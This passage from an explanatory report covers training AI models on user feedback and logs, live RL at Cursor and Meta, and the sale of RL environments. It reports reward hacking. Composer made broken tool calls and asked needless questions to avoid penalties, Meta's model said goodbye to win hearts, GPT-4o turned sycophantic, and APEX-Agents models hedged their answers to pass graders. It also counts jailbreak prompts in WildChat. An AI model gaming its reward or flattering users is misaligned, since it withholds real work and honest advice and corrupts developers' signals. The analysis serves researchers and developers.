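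The results from WildChat are more mixed. Prompts whose answers users praised were of higher average quality than the rest, perhaps because people were thanking the model for a good answer to a difficult, specific request. But Zhao and colleagues also counted nearly 10,000 uses of just seven well-known jailbreak prompts in the dataset. A developer who rewarded every praised answer without checking what the praise was for would make a model both more helpful and less safe.

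Complaints are less suspect. Liu and colleagues checked whether they mostly came from people angry at a refusal, and found that refusals made up less than 3% of the replies users complained about. The share was also below 3% for replies that users praised and for those they neither praised nor complained about. Most complaints seem to be about unsatisfactory answers rather than refusals.

### Does it help to know what the user complained about?

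In the earliest of these studies, training on chats that users had praised improved a model slightly more than training on random chats. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to extract 173,859 pieces of feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on about 8,400 examples that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's in 78% of comparisons. But the original had only been pretrained, not taught to hold a conversation, and fine-tuning it on the same number of random chats gave a 75% win rate. Selecting praised examples therefore added about three points with GPT-4 as the judge, and four or six with two other judges. Adding examples of complaints raised the 78% to 79%.

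Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is more useful than the fact that someone complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions whose original answers had drawn complaints. In one version they gave it only the question, and in the other they also gave it the original answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on 20,000 such answers, so that each model would learn to give users what they wanted without being asked twice. For comparison, they trained on new answers to randomly chosen questions. They also trained on the original conversations using KTO, a method that needs only replies marked good or bad.

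The models took two tests, with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench consists of 80 short, two-part questions that researchers wrote, and scores run up to 10. WildBench uses longer and more complex requests from real users, and its scores can be negative. These are the results for training on WildChat:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
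| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, marked good or bad (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to questions that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but much worse ones on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. Training on LMSYS-Chat-1M gave the same pattern on WildBench, while on MT-Bench the complaints helped Vicuna but not Mistral.

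Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the instructions less closely. Suppose the analyst gets her forecast and then asks for it as a table. A model trained to answer her first message with a table learns to produce tables that nobody requested.

Another of their results supports this explanation. They had a reward model compare the two kinds of new answer for LMSYS questions. When it could see the complaint, it preferred the answer that used the complaint about half the time (48%). When it saw only the original question, that fell to 19%. Using the complaint made the answer worse for anyone who didn't already know what the user would say next.

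The random questions produced the best WildBench scores in the table without any information about what users thought. Zheng and colleagues had found something similar when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M. A model trained on 39,000 conversations that users had voted for, all with open models, scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, while one trained on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, chosen without regard to votes, scored 6.03. The second set also contained more text, so the comparison isn't exact, but ordinary answers from a strong model seem to be better training data than user-preferred answers from a weak one.

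### Self-distillation from follow-ups

Kleine Buening and colleagues find the faulty words in a reply without needing new answers. They use a form of distillation, in which one model is trained to match the probabilities that another assigns to each token. Here the same model fills both roles, but as the teacher it is also given the user's next message.

1. Take from the log the conversation so far ($x$), the assistant's reply ($y$) and the user's next message ($o$).
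2. Give the model the conversation so far and compute the probability it assigns to each token of the reply.
3. Add the user's next message to the prompt, labelled as a future message, and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. For each token $y_i$, calculate the advantage:

$$A_i=\log p(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the reply.

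5. Update the model so that, without seeing the follow-up, it becomes more likely to produce tokens with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

Suppose the draft says "The union has not balloted its members" and the analyst replies that it did so last week. The model might give the word "not" a probability of 0.30 before reading her reply and 0.06 afterwards. The advantage is then

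$$\log 0.06-\log 0.30\approx-1.6,$$

and training makes "not" less likely there. A word whose probability rose from 0.30 to 0.45 would have an advantage of about +0.4. A thumbs down would count against the whole reply, but this method can pick out the one word that was wrong. If the analyst had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would hardly have moved, and the model would have learned almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with an email draft followed by "What is 27*4?" and found advantages close to zero throughout.

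It is less clear what a general model would gain from the analyst's correction. Knowing that this union has voted doesn't help a model forecast strikes at other ports. The update is useful to a general model only if it also teaches something broader, such as checking for a ballot before forecasting a strike. Lessons from complaints about tone or format probably carry over more easily, because the same preferences come up in many conversations.

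The method also assumes that a user's follow-up usually points towards a better answer. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses follow-ups to steer a model without retraining it, makes a similar assumption. It lists ways the assumption can fail in a given conversation: the user may be moving on to the next part of the task, the model may misunderstand the feedback, or the user's goals may have changed.

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a dataset of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues selected for signs of feedback. About 14,000 of them included a follow-up message, which gave roughly 50,000 examples. The table shows each model's scores before and after training.

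| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

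Qwen3-8B improved on every test, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got worse on the hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding. Neither Olmo model gained as much as two points on any test.

On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another model judges the answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The largest gain on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, which don't depend on a judge's preferences, was 1.3 points. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's improvement on it amounts to about six more correct answers.

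The choice of conversations mattered. With a random sample of WildChat of the same size, Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score on the hard prompts fell by 0.6. Training a model to imitate the logged replies was much worse. It halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9, and lowered its MMLU-Pro score by about seven points, because some of the replies came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The users' messages may therefore be the only part of an old log worth training on.

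The method had a far larger effect when it was used to suit one person's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a model play a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. Adapting a model this way could make the analyst's own assistant more pleasant to use, but it isn't much of an improvement to a general model, because another customer might want the opposite.

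### Reinforcement learning from users' requests

Work from Meta shows the same contrast between individual and general gains. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise each WildChat user's preferences from their past conversations, for example that someone likes numbers and evidence. They used these summaries, which they called personas, to train Llama 3.1 8B in two ways.

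In "user-guided rewrites", the model revised an answer in response to the user's complaint, and the team used the old and new versions as a preference pair. Only about a quarter of user messages contained such a complaint, so the team used a second method, "user-based rewards", for the rest. The model wrote 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model, given the persona, picked the best and the worst.

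Each method had a baseline that left out the user's opinion. In one, the model rewrote its answers without seeing the complaint, and in the other, the reward model scored answers without the persona. The table's first column shows how often OpenAI's o3 judged that a particular user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original one.

| Training | Win rate for individual users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
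|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without the persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with the persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

For individual users, the complaint added 5.7 points and the persona added 3.4. On the general tests, neither added much more than a point. Yet the reward model, with no information about the user, raised the AlpacaEval score from 20.9 to 77.0. Apart from the realistic questions that users supplied, nearly all of the improvement came from the reward model.

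Jin and colleagues also used a reward model to discard rewrites that were no better than the original, along with other poor examples. Without this filtering, the gains fell from 23.4 to 2.5 points for individual users and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the general tests. A developer with many logged conversations but no good way to grade answers would get little from them.

They also found that conversations from 1,268 users were more useful than the same amount of data from ten users. If that holds more widely, a specialised forecasting tool with a few hundred customers would be a worse source of training data than a popular chatbot, unless its customers asked unusually valuable questions.

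Jin and colleagues also report better reasoning, with average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. But no real users were involved. The team took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematical problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and turned those marks into comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The experiment suggests that showing a model where a mistake is helps it even without the correct answer. It doesn't show that ordinary users notice such mistakes or report them, though the analyst might, because she is an expert in her field.

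### Small models, old logs and artificial judges

None of these experiments trained a model with more than about eight billion parameters, and it is unclear how the results would change for a leading model. Kleine Buening and colleagues think self-distillation works best when the model can understand the follow-up, which favours larger models. But a larger model makes fewer of the mistakes that WildChat's users complained about, so it has less to learn from those complaints.

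The logs are also old. Most of the complaints are about models from 2023 and early 2024, and Liu and colleagues cite the lack of newer logs as an obstacle. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards because much of the later traffic doesn't look like conversation. AI companies have newer logs, with complaints about their current models, so their results could be considerably better than these.

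Using models as judges adds further doubt. They tend to favour long answers and their own style, which can inflate a gain, but they can also miss a real one. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often preferred a standard answer to one tailored to the user, until they told it what that user wanted. Even then, it agreed with human judges only 57% of the time, though the humans agreed with each other only 63% of the time. Jin and colleagues did ask ten people to compare answers, and these people preferred the trained models to the original Llama in 73% to 74% of cases. But the reported human comparison was with the original Llama, so it doesn't show how much the users' opinions contributed.

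Newer work focuses on choosing feedback more carefully. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) turns users' replies into explicit rules for a better answer and ignores any reply that strays from the original question. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot already in public use, still calls reinforcement learning on users' behaviour an open research question.

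The most important missing experiment would compare, at equal cost, training on logs with training on expert-written answers or on questions and answers generated by a model. A developer needs that comparison to decide whether to use its logs. Shi and colleagues compare WildFeedback with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose the better answers, but the two differ in size and in the questions they contain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of users' opinions. A fair test would give two teams the same budget and starting model. One team would clean and filter real conversations, the other would buy or generate data, and people who didn't know how either model was trained would compare the results. Training on logs might still produce the better model, because a developer that already runs a popular chatbot gets millions of realistic questions at almost no extra cost. If it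 did, the test should also include real questions with the users' reactions removed, because in these studies the questions alone account for most of the gain.

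## What have companies gained from training on live user behaviour, and what went wrong?

Companies that run their own assistants can train a model on how people react to it today, release the new version and watch the reactions again, which researchers with public logs can't do. The published gains are modest and mostly concern coding tools. Several companies also found that their models had learned to earn good reactions without doing better work.

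### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor first used this method for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

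$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users.
2. It collects billions of tokens from their sessions and turns their reactions into rewards.
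3. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
4. It runs the new version through regression tests, which check that nothing important has got worse. One of them, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The speed matters because of how the model learns. Jain gives the formula for the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$:

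$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward. The average is correct only if the actions come from the model with those exact weights. After an update, the old data comes from a slightly different model. The updated model may have stopped making a mistake that is common in the old data, and started making one that no user has reacted to yet. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are noisy even when the data is fresh, so each update needs a large batch. Training on stale data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

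*CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta tested whether newer data improves a chatbot that plays characters users create. The company used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Among people who used the chatbot at all, engagement was 10.6% higher with the model trained on the newer prompts.

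### Small gains in coding tools

Companies usually measure these improvements with an A/B test, in which they randomly give some users the new version and others the old one. For Composer 1.5, Cursor reports that edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and that latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. If the 2.28% is a relative change, a starting rate of 70% would rise to about 71.6%. Cursor ran the test itself and published no confidence intervals, sample sizes or starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change might be chance.

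Users also adapt to a model, which makes A/B tests harder to interpret. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a model can raise its score by getting people to ask for things it already does well. If programmers stopped giving Composer difficult jobs, more of its edits would persist. A test may also underrate a new model if it ends before users discover what the model has become good at.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. They benefited from fewer interruptions. GitHub's results for next edit suggestions, a similar feature in Copilot, follow the same pattern after the first release. The last column assumes acceptance rate means the share of displayed suggestions that users accept.

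| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

But GitHub says it trained this feature differently. It first used internal pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review, and the resulting model performed worse than an ordinary one. Finished changes leave out abandoned edits and the moments when the model should suggest nothing. GitHub then recorded internal volunteers as they edited code, which worked much better, and later added RL with a reasoning model as the grader. The two companies started from different points, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Still, they suggest that a company can get much of this benefit without training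 on live user behaviour.

GitHub has also trained Copilot models on data from Microsoft employees' use of the product. It reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in multiple languages, but gives no figures. It made this claim while announcing its opt-out policy for individual users, so it had a reason to stress the benefits. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean better suggestions. GitHub acknowledges in *The road to better completions* that focusing on that rate can favour short, simple suggestions, and it now also counts how many of the suggested characters programmers keep.

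### How Composer avoided penalties

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor originally discarded any example in which its model, Composer, made an invalid call to the tools it uses to read files and run commands. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

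In the other case, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful because users' requests are often ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage the model from asking questions when it should have been editing. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, so the company changed the reward function until the rate of edits stabilised.

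Cursor deliberately gives Tab a score of zero for showing nothing, which is better than the likely penalty for a poor suggestion, so that Tab stays quiet when it has nothing good to suggest. In both failures, Composer escaped a penalty in much the same way, by making a broken tool call or asking an unnecessary question, but its users wanted the work done. A forecasting tool could develop the same habit if its maker scored only the forecasts it gave, since it could avoid hard questions by asking the analyst for more detail.

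Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a good argument for code, which soon fails if it is wrong, but a weaker one for conversation, where users may reward behaviour that the developer should be trying to prevent.

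### Rewarding hearts at Meta

Users of Meta AI can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety while training Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's general models.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%), and a larger weight raised it by 28% (19% to 37%). These intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treat every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. The larger gain would likely remain statistically significant after a correction, but the smaller one might not. Hearts are also rare, so a 28% increase means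 only about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000.

But training for hearts lowered the model's average helpfulness score, by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the larger one. Users often give a heart as they leave, and the model learned to say goodbye more often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% with the larger weight, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it could do little to make the assistant more accurate.

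Meta had similar trouble with thumbs-up ratings for its character chatbot. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and to skip them when the model asked a useful clarifying question. A model rewarded for thumbs up would therefore ask too few questions, whereas Composer had asked too many. Meta used the ratings only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward in RL.

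Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement. The exception, version 12, reduced engagement among active users by 2.9%. Meta's reward model had scored it above the previous version 71% of the time on conversations from the public, but only 44% of the time on conversations from internal testers. The company concluded that it had optimised version 12 too heavily for an imperfect reward, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

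### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

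OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't report testing it without the ratings. The ratings are a plausible cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the sycophancy came from them.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, among other things, and the company had used the same kind of data to train the model, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and testing.

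After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a launch despite good A/B results, and to give more weight to what testers notice when they use a model. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first.

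In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help when users later discover they got bad advice, but many never find out, and a flattered user can stay satisfied for a long time.

### When the user prefers the wrong forecast

Sycophancy is a greater danger for decision-support tools than for coding tools, because people often learn too late, or never, whether the advice was right. Suppose the insurance analyst expected the union talks to succeed and put the chance of a port closure at 20%. If one draft said 25% and another 70%, she might well prefer the first, copy it into her report and return to the tool the next week. Her rating, the text she kept and her return visit would all count in favour of the 25% draft. If the port later closed,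 that draft would have a Brier score of 0.56, compared with 0.09 for the 70% draft (lower is better).

A tool that agrees with her also defeats the purpose of asking, because she may become more confident when the two forecasts match, even though the second only repeats her own.

The toolmaker could reward forecasts mainly for their accuracy once the outcome is known, and use ratings only for matters of taste such as length and layout. Before each release, it could send the model the same question from two imaginary users, one who expects the port to close and one who doesn't. The two forecasts should be nearly identical unless one user offers new evidence.

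Strategic advice is harder to evaluate, because there may never be an outcome that shows whether it was good. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. That could reveal when a model wins approval at first but later loses the user's trust, though it wouldn't show whether the advice was correct.

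### Better products or better general models?

Most of these companies measured improvements in the product that supplied the data. Cursor's tests covered coding, and GitHub describes its next-edit model as task-specific. Meta AI is a general assistant, but training it to earn heart reactions mainly made its tone more cheerful, and the largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

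Tuning a model for one product can also make it worse at other things. Version 7 of Meta's character model scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and 66.6% on MBPP, a test of basic programming. The Llama model it came from scored 68.0% and 86.0%. Version 7 predates the public launch, so the public's reactions can't have caused the decline. But later gains in engagement aren't evidence that the model was getting better at mathematics or programming.

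The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's general models, comes closest to showing a wider benefit. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), it reports that training on feedback from real users improved results on five internal tests of coding agents, by 13.3 percentage points on one. Outsiders can't repeat these tests. All five involve coding, so they don't show whether the model also became better at forecasting or research.

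Even at Cursor, live feedback supplements other training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that started from Kimi K2.5, another company's general model, and then learned from a large set of coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Here a general model improved an assistant, the reverse of spillover.

The need for fresh data also limits how useful one product's rewards are to another developer. A record that users rejected Composer 1.5's edits is of little use for training a different model, because that model would have made different edits. But other developers can still use the task, the project files and the programmer's correction. SpaceXAI has already trained Grok on Cursor's session data.

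## How does professional work become a reinforcement-learning environment?

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score new attempts at a task, and finished work rarely comes with one. Code was among the first kinds of work that companies turned into RL environments, partly because software projects already contain tests. Barber and Denain's interviewees now see strong growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and building spreadsheets, where someone usually has to write the grader from scratch.

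### Turning a credit memo into an environment

Suppose a bank analyst wrote a memo on whether to lend to a packaging company. The company's cash flow the previous year was $3.75 million, and with the new loan it would owe $2.5 million a year in debt payments. Cash flow seemed to cover the payments 1.5 times. But the analyst noticed that $1 million of the cash flow was a one-off insurance payout. Without it, cash flow covered the payments only 1.1 times, below the bank's minimum of 1.25, so she recommended declining the loan.

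A company could rebuild this as an environment using the method that Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) used in *APEX-Agents* to build a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work. They work at Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data and tests.

The builder first gathers the borrower's accounts, the loan application, the bank's lending policy and some emails, and changes the names and figures. The builder also includes irrelevant files, because finding the right document is part of the job. The simulated projects in APEX-Agents, called "worlds", contain 166 files on average. Teams of professionals created the worlds by playing partners, analysts and customers for five to ten days, sending each other emails and drafting real documents.

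The model also needs tools, and a typical APEX-Agents world has nine applications, including mail, chat, spreadsheets and a PDF reader. Faults in these tools can distort training, because the model may learn to work around broken software. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a PowerPoint tool that returned an empty reply even when an edit had worked. Fixing this and other faults in the setup, and adding a few aids, raised one model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% before any training.

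The instruction could be "Write a two-page memo recommending whether to approve this loan, and state the coverage ratio." It shouldn't mention the insurance payout, because the task tests whether the model spots it. Vidgen and colleagues also tell the model that it must attempt the task and can't ask for help or clarification. An assistant would normally leave the decision to the analyst and could ask her about the payout, but in the environment the model practices doing the whole job alone.

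The rubric lists what a good memo must contain, with a weight for each item. The table shows how four attempts might score.

| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C | Attempt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes the insurance payout | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives the coverage ratio as 1.1 | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends declining the loan | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
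| Warns that one customer provides 45% of sales | 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Score** | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Score minus the average of 0.5** | | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Another model grades each memo by deciding whether it meets each criterion. In APEX-Agents, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the grading and agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 decisions. Such high agreement is possible because the experts wrote narrow criteria like "Gives the ratio as 1.1", which are easier to check than broad ones like "shows good judgement about the borrower".

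### Why the model needs both good and bad attempts

As with the port forecasts, training favours the attempts that scored above the average, which here are B and C. If all four memos had passed or all four had failed, every number in the last row would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

Partial credit makes identical scores less likely. If only a perfect memo counted, memos A to D would score 0, 0, 1 and 0, and training would discourage B as strongly as D, even though B got the main point right. Vidgen and colleagues rank models by the share of tasks they complete perfectly, but note that partial credit can be more informative for training.

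With pass-or-fail scoring, a hard task often teaches the model nothing simply by chance. If the model passes with probability $p$ and makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

At a 2% pass rate, 16 attempts would include both passes and failures 28% of the time, and 64 attempts would do so 73% of the time. Developers can therefore use harder tasks if they are willing to pay for more attempts.

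Some training methods also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Cursor doesn't, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, because this can magnify trivial differences between equally correct answers. Suppose four equally correct memos score 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00 because of a small penalty for length. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn the shortest memo's advantage of 0.01 into 1.4, while Attempt C, the only perfect memo in the table, would get 1.2. The model would learn more from a slight difference in length than from getting the loan decision right.

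### Checking for cheating and adjusting the difficulty

The builder has to remove the analyst's original memo from the files, or the model will learn to look for it. The model can also game the grading less obviously by giving several answers at once. A memo that says "coverage is 1.5, or 1.1 without the payout" meets the second criterion without committing to either figure.

Models hedged their answers on APEX-Agents. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* and say Mercor discovered it in early July 2026. Mercor revised the tasks so that each has one correct answer, told models not to hedge, and introduced a judge that gives hedged items a zero. The new judge also rejects more correct items (8.0%, up from 5.3%). In the credit example, a careful analyst might have good reason to mention both ratios, so the grader would need to check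 which one the recommendation relies on.

Someone who didn't write the task should then try it, because otherwise the builder can't easily tell a very hard task from an impossible one. For APEX-Agents, independent experts completed 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, and about one in ten needed a minor correction.

The builder can make the task harder by moving the explanation from the accounts to an email if the model nearly always catches the payout, or easier by adding a note to the accounts if it never does. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended mixing tasks that the model never passes with others that it passes 5% or 30% of the time, because the ones it never passes may become useful later. A developer might drop a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%. An environment can therefore become less useful for training as models improve, which sustains demand for new environments.

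### Who sells environments, and for how much?

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models. These figures come from a financial document seen by The Information, whose report 茄子 summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). The revenue covers expert feedback and evaluations as well as environments, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of it to contractors. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

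*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a market survey for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the annual revenue of Surge AI, a rival supplier of expert work, at nearly $1 billion. Scale AI was once among the largest suppliers, but several developers mostly stopped using it after Meta largely took it over, because they didn't want Meta to see which data they were buying. One of Scale's product heads told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work now involved RL, up from perhaps less than a quarter six months earlier.

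Turing and Handshake also began with human-labelled data and now sell environments. Mechanize focuses on software engineering. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies in January 2026, most of which had fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers.

Investors have since put more money into the field. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million from backers who include people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026). Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces (Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, 2026). There has also been some consolidation. Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment builder that Mercor's chief executive had backed (Dina, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, 2026).

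Prices are mostly private, and the figures below come from Barber and Denain's interviews and from SemiAnalysis.

| Product | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 for complex software engineering |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
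| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

OpenAI bought hundreds of copies of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $20,000 each, three hundred would cost $6 million. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. One billion dollars would be about 5% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

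Computing can also cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, and five training runs:

$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 \times 5 = \$2{,}400.$$

Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, uses this calculation to argue that cheap ones are a false economy. A developer's cost per token is probably well below $15, and many tasks need fewer tokens than the calculation assumes. But a bad task still wastes whatever the developer spends running it.

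Mechanize's founders say developers pay more per item for evaluations than for training tasks. Developers need far fewer evaluations, and researchers who rely on the results want cleaner cases. A carefully written test for a professional assistant may therefore be better than much of what developers buy for training.

### Where the work comes from

The safest source is an expert who invents a case. For APEX-Agents, Mercor used 256 experts with an average of almost 13 years' experience, and two-thirds of the worlds involve only fictional companies. But good invented work is slow to produce. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained less about finding experts than about managing them, checking quality and making sure they weren't using a chatbot to write the tasks.

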